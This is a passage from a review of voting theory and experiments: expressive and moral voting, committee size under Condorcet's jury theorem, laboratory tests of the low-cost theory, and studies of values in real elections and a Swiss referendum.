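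This alone does not overturn the theorem. Jurors with the weaker kind of evidence can follow it some of the time and ignore it the rest, and a large jury that does so still almost always reaches the right verdict under majority rule. Requiring unanimity does more harm, as Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998. Suppose each of twelve jurors has evidence that is right 70% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Under unanimity, a vote to acquit matters only if the other eleven vote guilty, which suggests that they have evidence of guilt. In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty 82% of the time, and the jury convicts 21% of innocent defendants and only 52% of guilty ones. Eleven such jurors deciding by simple majority would convict about 8% of innocent defendants.

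### Norms against evidence

Jurors who care only about the verdict have a reason to use their evidence. *Mixed Motives and the Optimal Size of Voting Bodies* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) adds an expressive motive, which can conflict with the evidence. These voters can miss a goal they all share, unlike the taxpayers who knowingly pass a measure none of them wants.

On the shelter panel, evidence is right 60% of the time. Half the members feel it is right to demand sobriety and half feel it is wrong, and these feelings are unrelated to which policy works. Suppose each member values a correct panel decision at v = $100 and gets an expressive payoff of d = $1 from voting in line with her norm.

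Consider a member whose norm favours one policy and whose evidence favours the other. If she votes on her evidence and her vote decides the result, she makes it right with probability r and wrong with probability 1 − r. So she follows her evidence if

p(2r − 1)v ≥ d

With these figures, conflicted members vote on the evidence only if p is at least 5%. While everybody does so, votes tend to split 60 to 40 and p falls quickly as the jury grows, from 20% with 11 members to 5.2% with 43 and 4.9% with 45. Beyond 43 members, some of the conflicted members switch to their norms, which makes the vote closer and keeps p at 5%. With 257 members, the same threshold as in the vote on the $100 tax, p can no longer reach 5% and everybody votes by norm.

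| Members | Conflicted members who follow their evidence | Majority is right | If everyone followed the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 43 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| 51 | 89% | 90% | 93% |
| 101 | 48% | 83% | 98% |
| 201 | 17% | 69% | 99.8% |
| 257 or more | 0% | 50% | over 99.9% |

A panel of 101 is no more accurate than a panel of 21, and a panel of 201 is about as accurate as a panel of five. If d, the value of voting by norm, were 10 cents instead of $1, the best size would rise only from 43 to 129, because p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, falls exponentially with panel size while people vote on the evidence.

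Morgan and Vardy prove that enlarging a voting body always reduces its accuracy over some range of sizes, however small the expressive motive. They also find that large bodies do no better than a coin flip unless the conflict between the two motives is very low. Adding informed voters can therefore make decisions worse, even when it costs nothing.

Accuracy can fall as a panel grows even if it later recovers. Suppose, in the example, that the evidence changes the norms of half the people it contradicts. Accuracy still rises to a first peak of 91% at 43 members, then falls to 84% at 99. From that size on, everybody votes by norm, but 55% of the norms now point to the right answer, so accuracy rises again. It passes 91% at about 180 members and approaches 100% as the panel grows further.

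How low the conflict must be depends on how norms are distributed. If norms are evenly split, even a slight tendency for evidence to change them is enough for a sufficiently large body to choose the better policy. But suppose everybody starts out believing that sobriety rules are right. When having no rule is the better policy, 60% of members see evidence for that, but they win a large vote only if more than five in six of them change their norms. Otherwise a large body always passes the sobriety rule, which is the better policy half the time.

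These results apply less to an ordinary jury than to a referendum. In a group of 11 members with the same evidence, following a norm would have to be worth more than $4 to a member to outweigh the $100 at stake in the decision. A juror who may send somebody to prison probably values the verdict at much more than $100.

### Wanting to have voted correctly

Rewarding people for voting correctly can also fail, even though it addresses one possible cause of the problem, an expressive payoff that doesn't depend on the truth. Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek (2021) show this in *When Voters Like to be Right*. Their opening example is Hillary Clinton, who as a senator voted to support military intervention in Iraq and later called it a mistake. Many pundits thought the vote lost her the 2008 presidential nomination.

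In one example, a committee chooses between options a and b. Everyone knows beforehand that a has an 80% chance of being the right choice. Each member also receives private evidence that is right 75% of the time. Each gets 100 if the committee chooses correctly and 1 if her own vote is correct.

Suppose the odds were four to one in favour of a, and one member then receives evidence that is three to one in favour of b. The odds are now four to three in favour of a, so she thinks a is right with probability 4/7, or 57%. If she wants her own vote to be correct, she should vote for a. So should every other member, whatever their evidence. The committee then always chooses a and is right 80% of the time, the same as if its members had no evidence.

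Without the expressive payoff of 1, members with evidence for b would vote for b often enough to reveal what they knew, and a large committee would almost always be right. The expressive payoff makes a vote for a worth 1/7 more to such a member. In a large committee, this is more than she can expect to gain from the chance that her vote improves a decision worth 100.

If members value a correct decision 100 times as much as a correct vote, the equilibrium in which they vote on their evidence disappears at around 57,000 members. When Midjord and colleagues raise the payoff for a correct vote to half the value of a correct decision, it disappears at 23. If those 23 people all voted on their evidence, they would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with 80% when they all vote for a. The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs can have that many members.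 Newham and Midjord estimated from these committees' votes that an expert's private evidence misleads her 17.5% to 27.5% of the time, and that the prior chance of a drug being good ranges from 44% to 84%. The example's assumptions about evidence are therefore realistic, but nobody has measured whether FDA advisers value a correct vote half as much as a correct decision.

Smaller committees are affected too. In the case where both rewards are the same size for a and b, members lean towards the option that looked more likely beforehand, which makes a committee too conservative. The information survives in a large committee only if

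(π / (1 − π)) × (k_a / k_b) lies between (1 − r)/r and r/(1 − r)

where π is the prior chance that a is right, and k_a and k_b are the payoffs for correctly voting a and b. If k_a and k_b are equal, this means that neither option may look more certain beforehand than one person's evidence is reliable. In the example, 80% is more than 75%, so the committee fails. To repair it, the reward for correctly voting b would have to be between 1⅓ and 12 times the reward for correctly voting a. In other words, an organisation that holds experts to account should reward a correct unpopular judgement more than a correct popular one.

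Laslier and Weibull find that a dislike of voting against one's own beliefs, however slight, restores Condorcet's theorem in large committees, and that publishing individual votes can do the same if members care about their reputation. These findings are compatible with larger juries deciding worse in other cases, because Laslier and Weibull assume that each person's evidence is strong enough to settle her own opinion. Wanting to be right makes people vote on their evidence if it is right 80% of the time and the prior is 75%, but makes them ignore it if those figures are reversed.

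### Voters who like to back the winner

People may also enjoy having voted for the winner. Callander (2008), in *Majority rule when voters like to win*, adds this motive to the wish to elect the better candidate and finds many equilibria, most of which use voters' information badly. Without a dominant front-runner, a large electorate almost surely elects the better candidate in the best equilibria. In races with a front-runner, no equilibrium uses the information effectively.

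When everybody in a large electorate votes on the evidence, the better candidate almost always wins, so backing the winner amounts to being right. In an open race, a voter whose evidence favours B thinks B will probably win, and both motives lead her to vote for B. If A is a strong enough favourite, she still expects A to win despite her evidence, and she votes for A.

Callander also found that a group can use its information to elect the worse candidate. If everybody in an open race is expected to vote against the evidence, the worse candidate almost always wins. Voters who think B is better expect A to win, so they vote for A. Nobody gains by switching as long as p is small.

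### Mixed motives and talk

Members of real committees have different motives. Midjord and colleagues sort the members of a large committee by how they vote once p no longer matters. Some follow their evidence, some always vote for a, some always vote for b, and a few may vote against their evidence. Suppose each member's evidence is right 75% of the time, 30% of members follow it, 40% always vote for a and 30% always vote for b. When b is right, it gets 52.5% of the vote, so a large committee chooses correctly. If 50% always vote for a and 20% always vote for b, b gets only 42.5% and loses even when it is right. A minority that follows the evidence can be enough for a correct decision, provided that roughly as many members always vote for a as always vote for b.

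A different voting rule can correct for partisans who do not vote with their evidence. In the second committee, option a gets about 72.5% of the vote when it is right and 57.5% when it is wrong, so requiring two thirds for a would give the right result almost every time. Midjord and colleagues prove that some such threshold exists whenever more people vote with their evidence than against it. Finding it requires knowing how many partisans there are and how reliable the evidence is. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2024) offers some support for changing the voting rule. It finds that, of all possible procedures for a committee known to be biased towards one option, the best is still a vote.

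All of these models keep each person's evidence private and fixed until the vote. *More, better or different?* (2024) objects that people's competence can change in the time that usually passes between the announcement of a vote and the vote itself. Members can also talk. Laslier and Weibull, following Peter Coughlan, show that a straw vote before the real one can lead everyone to reveal their evidence honestly, as long as members have similar beliefs and similar views about which mistakes are worse. Members with extreme views may misreport their evidence.

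Discussion helps people who want to have voted correctly more than people who want to vote by their norms. In Midjord and colleagues' committee, members who want to be right will vote for b once everyone knows that most of the evidence favours it. On the shelter panel, even complete certainty about the better policy would raise the gain from a decisive vote only from $20 to $100. All members would then vote by their norms once the panel reached about 6,400 members, instead of 257.

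A stricter voting rule can also counter the effect of the norms. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, find that a committee can reach the best decision despite expressive payoffs if its members talk first and then decide by unanimity. If b passes only with every vote, and everybody has just agreed that b is right, each member's vote is decisive, so a small expressive payoff no longer tempts her to vote for a. Unanimity can therefore help a committee that has talked honestly, even though it leads jurors who don't talk to convict the innocent.

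### How large should a committee be?

Condorcet's theorem alone implies that every committee should be as large as possible. With expressive payoffs, the best size depends on how reliable each person's evidence is, how much members care about the result, and how much they care about their own vote. Nobody knows the last two precisely, but in the shelter example the panel is right 83% of the time whether it has 21 members or 101. An organiser who is unsure may as well choose the smaller panel, which takes up the time of 80 fewer people.

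The best committee size can be smaller still when an expert with his own agenda advises the members. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* finds that a committee of more than five is then never strictly better. However, Midjord and colleagues point out that a reward for voting correctly may encourage people to turn out or gather evidence, an effect their model leaves out. Members of a large committee otherwise have little reason to gather evidence.

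Jury size also matters less if the organiser separates questions of fact from questions of principle. A small panel that talks before voting can judge whether sobriety rules get more people housed, a factual question on which norms only add noise. The town can ask all its voters whether it is right to demand sobriety regardless of the effect on housing.

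## What laboratory experiments show

The best panel size in Morgan and Vardy's model and the size at which a town starts to pass taxes that none of its residents wants both depend on d, the value a person places on casting a moral vote. Both calculations used made-up values of d. Since 1992, experimenters have tried to find out whether people have such a payoff, and whether it persists as p, the chance that one vote decides, becomes small.

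In most of the experiments, participants choose between an option that pays them more and one that helps a charity or spreads the money more evenly, and the experimenter varies p. People who care only about the result should vote the same way at every p. According to the low-cost theory, some participants should switch to the generous option once p(x − δ) falls below their d. It is hard to change p alone, and experimenters have tried lotteries over a single person's choice, real ballots and random-dictator votes.

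### Lotteries over one person's choice

John Carter and Stephen Guerette ran the first test in 1992, without having anyone vote. They thought Tullock's comparison between refusing to give to charity and voting for a tax would not work as an experiment because it changes too much at once. A vote binds the people who opposed it, and a charity gains far more from $100 given by everybody than from $100 given by one donor. According to Tyran and Wagner, each participant instead decided alone how much of $2 to give away, and the decision took effect with either a high or a low probability. The results weakly supported the theory, but this support disappeared at other stakes.

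A design like this can detect only expressive people whose d lies between the expected prices it tests. If p falls from 90% to 10%, the expected price of giving away the whole $2 drops from $1.80 to 20 cents. Someone whose d is $3 gives at both prices, and someone whose d is 5 cents gives at neither, so neither changes their behaviour. A result of "no effect" may therefore mean that the experimenter chose the wrong prices.

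Chen and Schonger's experiment with shredded envelopes used the same idea with far more participants, and average gifts did rise as the decision became less likely to count. But unlike a voter, a lone donor has no fellow voters to blame or follow, and her decision commits nobody else's money.

### Real ballots

In 1996 Alastair Fischer asked a class of 82 students to make eight choices, without feedback between them. For each choice, a draw would pick one student to receive 200 Australian dollars, which that student would either keep or lose to a charity. Four of the choices involved public voting, where classmates' opinions matter, so the four private choices are the better test.

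Under one private rule, each student decided what would happen to the money if the draw picked her. Under another rule, the whole class voted on it, and Fischer estimated that a single vote had about a 1% chance of tipping the majority. Tyran and Wagner point out that a student's chance of deciding the outcome was almost the same under both rules, 1.2% and 1%, so the low-cost theory predicts no difference between them. That inference is doubtful for a selfish student, who gets the money only if the draw picks her. In expectation, a generous choice costs her $2.44 under the private rule, while a generous vote costs her about two cents, because it changes what she gets only if it tips the class and the draw picks her.

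Under a third rule, the majority of the other students decided, so a student's vote had no effect on her own money. Tyran and Wagner report no significant difference across the whole class between the rules where p was above zero and those where it was zero, a result that Fischer's paper leaves out. The difference is significant among the 20 students who changed their answer at least once, so even on a generous reading the theory describes at most a quarter of the class.

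In *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2004), Jean-Robert Tyran gave 220 people in classrooms about $10 each and had them vote, in electorates of 10 or 30, on whether to donate all of it to charity. If the proposal passed, everybody paid in one version, and only those who had voted yes paid in the other. For a voter who is sure that the proposal will pass, voting yes costs almost nothing in the first version, because she will pay anyway, but it costs the full $10 in the second. Tyran also varied the share of yes votes needed, from 1% to 99%, and asked people how many yes votes they expected.

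Under the low-cost theory, yes votes in the first version should be most common among people who expect the count to be far above or below the threshold. Tyran found instead that approval rose with the approval people expected from others. He concluded that expressive voting was common but that the low-cost theory failed to explain it, because expectations seemed to change the benefit of a moral vote rather than its cost. If so, people get more satisfaction from voting yes when they expect others to do the same, and d is not a constant.

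The same correlation could instead reflect the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. A person who has decided to vote yes may expect many yes votes for that reason alone. Egbert and Bischoff, in *Voting Experiments*, repeated Tyran's experiment with added treatments and found evidence of false consensus but no evidence that people followed the crowd.

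This is a problem for any test that relies on voters' stated expectations. Suppose the threshold is one half, yes voters expect 70% approval and no voters expect 30%. Neither group expects a close vote, so a researcher can learn from their answers how they voted but very little about how they respond to p.

One remedy is for the experimenter to change voters' expectations, as Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert did in a larger 2013 study with 418 participants and eight referendums on gifts to charity. They gave voters varying information about average approval in earlier referendums. People voted for donations more often when they thought the charity important, when it was popular with others, and when they believed their own vote was unlikely to decide the outcome. This supports the low-cost theory, but it also suggests that voters follow the crowd, an effect the two researchers had not found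 in their replication. Tyran and Wagner regret that the study does not report how strong each motive was.

Two further experiments used votes on sharing money within the group. Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber formed groups of five, with two rich members, two in the middle and one poor, and had each group decide by majority vote whether to take money from the rich and give it to the poor. They paid participants for correctly predicting the number of yes votes. Rich voters who thought their vote would decide the outcome were no less likely to support the transfer than other rich voters. In a related study by Wolfgang Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran, voters who thought their vote would be decisive supported redistribution less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

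In an experiment framed as a decision about a charitable donation, Ginzburg and colleagues varied the probability that a single vote is decisive by changing the size of the committee and the voting rule. Larger committees and stricter rules both raised the share of yes votes. The effect of stricter rules is more informative, because adding members also changes how many people pay and how much the charity gets, either of which might sway an altruist. Requiring more yes votes changes neither, so an altruist who cares only about the result has no reason to respond. Ginzburg and colleagues also used the votes to estimate how altruistic preferences, expressive preferences and depth of reasoning vary from person to person.

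### Ninety million voters in a laboratory

In all these designs, the experimenter decides which option is the moral one. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, objected that voters may disagree about that. Someone on the left may think it right to share money equally, while someone on the right may prefer the option that produces more of it.

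In an experiment in Groningen, 90 people, 15 per session, took part in 40 votes between option A, which paid everybody the same, and option B, which paid a larger total but divided it unequally. In each round, one third of the electorate earned more under B, another third earned nothing under B, and the rest earned the same under either option. Voting cost money, and the majority won.

The electorate had 3, 15, 300 or 90 million members. Computer voters made up the numbers, and each of them abstained half the time and otherwise voted at random. By the formula Wiese and Jong-A-Pin used, p falls from 50% with three voters to about 1 in 16,000 with 90 million. (Their paper prints the last figure as 0.00006%, which seems to be the right proportion with a percent sign added by mistake.)

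| Electorate | Human voters | Human voters who abstained | Share of human votes for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 61% |
| 15 | 15 | 39% | 61% |
| 15 | 3 | 38% | 52% |
| 300 | 15 | 45% | 55% |
| 90 million | 15 | 49% | 46% |

Turnout fell as the electorate grew, and it fell fastest among people who described themselves as neither left nor right. Over the whole experiment, these centrists abstained 55% of the time, compared with about 35% for everyone else. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin interpret this as support for expressive voting, since people with no view to express have little reason to pay for a vote that won't decide the outcome.

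The choices themselves fit the theory less well. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin report that left-wing voters kept to their ideology in large electorates, while right-wing voters became more egalitarian. But these findings are relative to the centrists, who shifted towards the unequal option. The estimated effects, which correct for who turned out, add up to a shift towards the unequal option in all three groups between the smallest electorate and the largest, by 45 percentage points among centrists, 29 on the left and 19 on the right. If equality is the moral choice, moral voting therefore fell as p fell.

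The computer voters may be partly responsible. In the largest electorate, only 15 of the many voters who would have benefited from equality were human, and participants may see little point in being fair to a program. With 15 voters, support for equality was nine points lower when twelve of them were computers, although Wiese and Jong-A-Pin found no significant effect once they controlled for other factors.

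Participants who stood to earn more under the unequal option still voted for equality in 12% of their decisions. Those who stood to earn less under the unequal option voted for it, and so for the larger total, in under 2% of theirs. Participants with nothing at stake cast 74% of their votes for equality. Participants therefore showed a moral preference, mostly for equality, but they did not vote on it more often when p was smaller.

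### Drawing one ballot

The best-known evidence for the low-cost theory is the random-dictator vote that Feddersen and colleagues used in their 2009 paper to test their own model. They recorded 2,826 decisions from 104 people, about 27 each. Participants faced the same choice as the voters in the model, in groups of 4 to 24. Varying the number of members who could vote moved p between 9% and 100%.

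Selfish votes became more common as p rose, with a marginal effect of 0.33, or about 30 percentage points over the range of the experiment. Moral votes barely changed, and if p had no effect, a change at least that large would occur by chance with probability 0.654. The group also chose the selfish option more often as p rose, with a marginal effect of 0.14.

These three results are consistent with one another. Suppose that at a p of 9%, 30% of active members vote for the fair option, 30% vote for the selfish one and 40% abstain, and that at a p of 100%, 30% still vote for the fair option, but 60% vote for the selfish one and 10% abstain. A coin toss decides the outcome when the draw picks an abstainer, so the selfish option's chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%. This 15-point increase is close to the 13 points implied by the marginal effect of 0.14.

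In the laboratory, moral bias came mainly from selfish people staying at home when their votes were unlikely to matter. There is little sign of the larger change Tullock imagined, in which a person who would choose selfishly alone votes generously in a crowd. An increase in such expressive votes could have been hidden, though, because altruists who vote only to affect the result should also stay at home when a single vote is unlikely to matter. According to Tyran and Wagner, fewer than half of those who voted chose the fair option, so it is not clear that a majority vote among the same people would have chosen it.

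Feddersen and colleagues found that altruism alone could account for the moral votes only if people gave implausible weights to other people's earnings. If an altruist abstains and is then drawn, a coin decides the result, so voting raises the fair option's chance of winning by only p/2. At a p of 9%, that is 4.5 points. If voting costs 10 cents, she is in effect paying $2.22 per fair outcome, on top of the premium she gives up when the fair option wins. Altruists of that kind should also vote less as p falls, as the selfish voters did, but the number of moral votes held steady.

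In *Non-consequentialist voting* (2012), Moses Shayo and Alon Harel gave voters different chances of deciding the outcome within a single group. They put 360 people into groups of six to divide $50. Four members of each group were regular voters whose pay depended on the result, and two were observers whose pay did not. A weighted draw picked the deciding ballot, and a regular voter's chance of being picked ranged from 0.01% to 24%. The share of regular voters who chose to divide the money equally rose from 29% when that chance was 24% to 40% when it was 0.01%. Tyran and Wagner report that the difference is significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be due to chance. Shayo and Harel call the effect significant and estimate that at least 12.5% of their participants cared about how they voted for its own sake.

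Between 75% and 100% of the observers voted for equality, whatever their chance of deciding. Tyran and Wagner note that this is much higher than the regular voters' share, even at the lowest p. If the regular voters shared the observers' idea of fairness, most of them did not vote for it even when doing so cost them a fraction of a cent. For these people, d was either close to zero or had shrunk along with p.

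Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) found no effect of p, the chance that a person's choice decides the outcome, in one of the largest of these experiments. They divided 459 people into groups of nine, gave members $5, $10 or $15 each, and asked whether to equalise the money. Some groups decided by majority vote. In the others, one member's choice decided, and the remaining eight said what they would have chosen, knowing that it made no difference. The value of p was 1 for the dictators, zero for the onlookers, and about 27% for the voters if each of the others was equally likely to vote either way. Overall, 49% of choices favoured equalising, and this share did not depend on p. The influence of political ideology on choices did not depend on p either, though it should have been stronger for people who could not lose money by expressing it.

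The onlookers provide a severe test, since a generous answer cost them nothing and even a tiny d should have been enough to produce one. However, their answers were hypothetical, and saying that you would share may be less satisfying than voting to share.

Voters often have unequal influence outside the laboratory too. Shareholders, for example, usually vote in proportion to their shares. Maaser and Stratmann's *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees* models a committee that can do something immoral for gain. In the model, members with more influence tend to support the immoral choice, and those with less tend to leave that to them. The moral votes therefore come from the members with the lowest p, as the low-cost theory predicts, but the committee as a whole behaves worse when influence is concentrated.

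### Telling moral votes from mistakes

As p falls, a careful vote becomes less worthwhile for a selfish person as well. A simple model of carelessness can produce nearly the same data as the low-cost theory. Suppose a selfish voter's chance of marking the moral option is

1 / (1 + e^(λpx))

where λ measures how closely she attends to money. If she makes this mistake 5% of the time when she alone decides, she makes it 33% of the time when p is 24%, and close to 50% of the time when p is 0.01%. She has no moral motive whatever, yet her moral votes multiply as p falls. When an experiment offers two options, only a moral share clearly above one half is beyond the reach of this explanation, and few of the experiments that manipulate p have produced one among people with money at stake.

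Charging people to vote helps rule out carelessness, because someone who can hardly tell the options apart should abstain and keep the money. Feddersen and colleagues did this. Shayo and Harel instead added a third way to divide the money, a safeguard that Tyran and Wagner call clever. This division paid the deciding voter the same but left the other three regular members worse off. Careless voters should choose it about as often as the equal division, while someone voting on moral grounds would avoid it. If the equal division gains votes and the third option does not, carelessness can't be the reason.

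Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, measured how often people vote for the other party by mistake by holding baseline elections that had no ethical option. Members of two groups each received 15 Danish kroner if their own party won and 5 if it lost. In the ethical version, members of the first group received 19 kroner if their party won and 15 if it lost, while the second group's payoffs stayed the same. Members of the first group could therefore give up 4 kroner each, about 80 cents, so that each member of the second received 10 more. If they voted for the other party more often than people did in the baseline, error alone could not explain it. In a third version, the second group received 19 kroner instead of 15 when its party won, so members of the first group who helped the second ended up poorer than the people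 they had helped.

The voters were a mixed group of non-students, and the electorates were unusually large for an experiment, with up to 600 people. Between 9% and 15% of voters who stood to gain from the other party voted for the ethical one. But 10% to 15% of the minority who stood to gain from the ethical party voted for the other party, which most people's interests favoured. These votes, which Morton and Tyran interpret as crowd-following, cancelled part of the gain from ethical votes. The ethical party did slightly better than it would have if people had voted only out of self-interest, but its advantage did not grow with the size of the electorate.

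Even a baseline of this kind is imperfect, because voting for the wrong party cost a member of the first group 10 kroner times p in the baseline but only 4 kroner times p in the ethical election. A careless voter would therefore make more mistakes in the ethical election. A better comparison would have kept the voter's own stake at 4 kroner in both.

Morton and Tyran's result on electorate size is hard to explain by the price of an ethical vote. By their estimates, p fell from 78% among six evenly divided voters to 0.09% among 600, so the expected price of an ethical vote fell from about 62 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. If the low-cost theory is right and people judged p roughly correctly, hardly anybody had a d between those two amounts. The people who voted ethically in the largest electorate would apparently have done so in the smallest too.

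### What the tests add up to

In 2016 Tyran and Wagner counted two tests that clearly supported the low-cost theory, three that supported it weakly and four that did not support it. The table adds five more, including Morton and Tyran's experiment, which Tyran and Wagner did not count, and Momsen and Ohndorf's votes on carbon offsets.

| What changed p | Clear support | Weak or partial support | No support |
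|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over one person's choice | Chen and Schonger | | Carter and Guerette |
| Real ballots | Bischoff and Egbert; Ginzburg and colleagues | Fischer; Höchtl and colleagues; Wiese and Jong-A-Pin; Momsen and Ohndorf | Tyran; Tyran and Sausgruber; Morton and Tyran |
| Random-dictator vote | Feddersen and colleagues | Shayo and Harel | Kamenica and Egan Brad |

In total, four studies clearly support the theory, five support it weakly and five do not. Newer studies, chiefly those by Chen and Schonger and by Ginzburg and colleagues, have strengthened the evidence for the theory but have not settled the question. Results are also inconsistent within each method of changing p.

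The labels are also a matter of judgement. Tyran and Wagner class the study by Höchtl and colleagues as weak support, although the difference it found was not significant. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin, who summarise some of the same literature, list Fischer's experiment as supportive and see weak support in Carter and Guerette's and in Tyran's, which Tyran and Wagner put among the failures. A count also gives an experiment with 82 students the same weight as one with 459 participants.

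### Why the results differ

The stakes may be part of the explanation, since an experiment detects only people whose d lies within the range of prices it offers. In the classroom votes, a donor gave up about $10. If $15 holders in Kamenica and Egan Brad's groups would have ended up with $10 each, a generous choice cost them $5 as dictators and about $1.37 as voters. Feddersen and colleagues used amounts of a dollar or so, where a smaller d is enough to change a choice. But stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Morton and Tyran's were also small, and Kamenica and Egan Brad's onlookers faced a price of zero.

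It may matter more whether people notice p, their chance of deciding the vote. In a random-dictator vote, the experimenter more or less tells participants what p is. Tyran and Wagner worry that this draws attention to a number that ordinary voters find hard to grasp and rarely think about. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin left participants to infer p from the size of the electorate, and those participants did not vote more morally as p fell. Ingolf Dittmann and colleagues (2014) studied what people would pay for the right to vote. Tyran and Wagner report that the amounts fitted neither instrumental nor expressive motives, but did fit voters who care about the result and misjudge p. Someone who greatly overestimates p in a large group will also overestimate how much money a moral vote is likely to cost them.

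This makes it harder to apply the supportive results to elections. If the effect appears mainly when someone points out p, it may be weak in a national vote, where nobody does. But a voter in a national election may vaguely sense, without being told, that one ballot among millions hardly matters, and that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Feeling responsible could have the opposite effect. Participants in a random-dictator vote can't divide the blame as they might in a majority vote, and if that keeps d from shrinking, the method favours the theory.

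Feess and colleagues' experiment on taking money from a charity bears directly on the low-cost theory, although they did not design it to test that theory. When one vote was enough to take the money, a member of an ordinary group had only about an 11% chance of casting the deciding vote, judging by how the groups voted. Yet these people were more willing to take the money than participants who knew that their own vote would decide the outcome, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

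Finally, many of the experiments were too small. Suppose 29% of people vote morally when p is high and 40% when it is low, as in Shayo and Harel's groups, and that each person votes once. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs about 290 people at each value of p. Shayo and Harel had 240 regular voters in total. Smaller studies will often miss a real effect of this size, and will tend to exaggerate it when they find it. Asking each person to vote many times helps, but participants who see p change from round to round may guess what the experimenter is looking for.

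An average also hides differences between people, and Tyran and Wagner urge experimenters to study these more closely. Only 20 of Fischer's 82 students ever changed their choice. Shayo and Harel's estimate of 12.5% is a minimum, but even if twice as many people cared about the act of voting, the other three quarters would vote the same way at every p. A group of nine would then contain about two people whose votes could change with p, and whether they affected the result would depend on how the other seven voted.

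## What real elections and referendums show

In real elections, nobody can set p, the chance that one vote decides the result, and nobody tells voters what it is. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether moral motives change how people vote and whether those motives are expressive. A voter may back the option she thinks right because she cares about the result (δ) or about having voted for it (d), so even strong evidence that moral motives change votes doesn't show that those motives are expressive.

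### Moral values and the choice of candidate

Psychologists distinguish universalist values, such as fairness to everyone, from communal ones, such as loyalty to one's group and respect for authority. *Moral Values and Voting* (Enke 2020) measured both in a 2017 survey of 4,011 American voters and subtracted the communal score from the universalist one. Enke also counted universalist and communal words in nearly 17,000 campaign documents. Donald Trump's language was more communal than that of any other presidential nominee since 2008, and the gap between him and Hillary Clinton was unusually wide. Enke therefore expected voters' values to matter a good deal in the 2016 election.

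A voter with more universalist values than about five in six other people was 21 percentage points less likely than an average voter to have chosen Trump over Clinton in 2016. The gap was still 14 points after Enke allowed for income, education, religiosity, population density and views on topics such as gun control and the size of government. Values alone accounted for about 26% of the variation in votes, while the other characteristics together accounted for 24%. Candidates' speeches did not predict every contest, though. In the 2008 Democratic primary, Barack Obama's language was more communal than Clinton's, yet he did better in counties with more universalist residents.

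Enke calls the whole paper descriptive. People may adopt the values of a candidate they already like, and his survey took place a year after the election. He replies that counties' values from before Trump entered politics also help predict where Trump did well. A more important limit here is that the measure captures which values people hold, not how far they would put those values before their own interests. It is almost unrelated to a survey measure of altruism.

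These data also cannot separate δ from d. In Enke's formal model, a voter's payoff comes from the result, because she is worse off if the winner's values differ from her own. But voters who simply enjoy the act of voting for a candidate who talks as they do would produce the same correlation. The correlation also holds among residents of the same county, who all face nearly the same p, so it cannot be used to infer the effect of p.

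*Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior* (Enke, Polborn and Wu, 2025) is closer to the question of whether people give up money for their values. In its theory, values weigh more in a person's vote as her income rises. For the 2023 draft, Enke and colleagues asked 1,198 American voters to divide 100 points among ten issues according to how much each would affect their choice of candidate. Five were social issues, such as abortion and immigration, and five were economic, such as taxes and health care. The researchers estimate that voters with household incomes below $10,000 give the social issues about 42 points in total, and that those with incomes of at least $150,000 give them between 47 and 48.

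The theory also predicts who votes against their economic interests. In two larger data sets, rich people with liberal moral values were over 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor people with conservative moral values were to vote Republican. This goes against the popular idea that moral values especially sway working-class voters.

Voters do seem to sacrifice money for their values, but the small chance that one vote will decide an election is a poor explanation of this pattern. With so small a chance, even a large tax should barely affect anyone's choice in a national election, whether they are rich or poor. A difference by income makes more sense if people choose as though their vote would count, because a given sum matters less to a richer voter, who might give it up for her values even if she alone decided. An expressive theorist can answer that economic issues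 are moral issues too. A voter may support a higher minimum wage because she thinks it fair, and the points do not show how much of her concern is for her own pay.

### A message about kind-hearted people

Most tests of expressive voting vary how much a moral vote is expected to cost the voter. Researchers in Switzerland instead tried to change the satisfaction voters get from casting one. Swiss farmers often burn off calves' horn buds, and in November 2018 the country voted on a proposal to subsidise farmers who let the horns grow. The money would have come from other farm subsidies, so hardly anyone except farmers would have paid for it. Opponents argued that farmers would tie up their horned cows, which might hurt the animals just as much. The proposal failed with 45.3% in favour.

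*Self-signaling in voting* (Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues, 2024) reports the field experiment on self-image mentioned earlier, which took place during this campaign. In the two weeks before the vote, some participants read a summary of research linking cruelty to animals with violence towards people. The summary concluded that kind-hearted people are also more caring towards animals, which would make a yes vote better evidence to the voter herself that she was a good person. A second group read that people who care about animals can be indifferent to humans, and a control group read neither message. Participants could then read arguments for the proposal, against it, both or neither. A few days after the ballot, 768 of them reported how they had voted.

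Among those who had read the kind-hearted message, 40.0% reported voting yes, compared with 36.4% of the control group. With around 270 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But the people who received the message had started out slightly less favourable to the proposal. When Mechtenberg and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitudes, the effect grew to 6.8 percentage points and was statistically significant, but it lost significance when they corrected for testing nine hypotheses.

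The effect on how people judged the arguments held up somewhat better. Nearly 80% of participants read the arguments on both sides. The message did not change what they read, but it made them find the arguments in favour more convincing. Mechtenberg and colleagues attribute between 16% and 39% of the effect on reported votes to this change.

The best non-expressive explanation is that the message made people care more about the cows. Someone who learns that people who torture animals are also more likely to attack humans may take cruelty more seriously and want the proposal to pass, which would raise δ. Similarly, the economist Robert Sugden suggested to Mechtenberg and colleagues that participants might have taken the message as expert support for being kind to animals, and the experiment cannot rule this out. A mere reminder of animal welfare is an unlikely cause, because the votes of the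 group that read the opposite message hardly changed.

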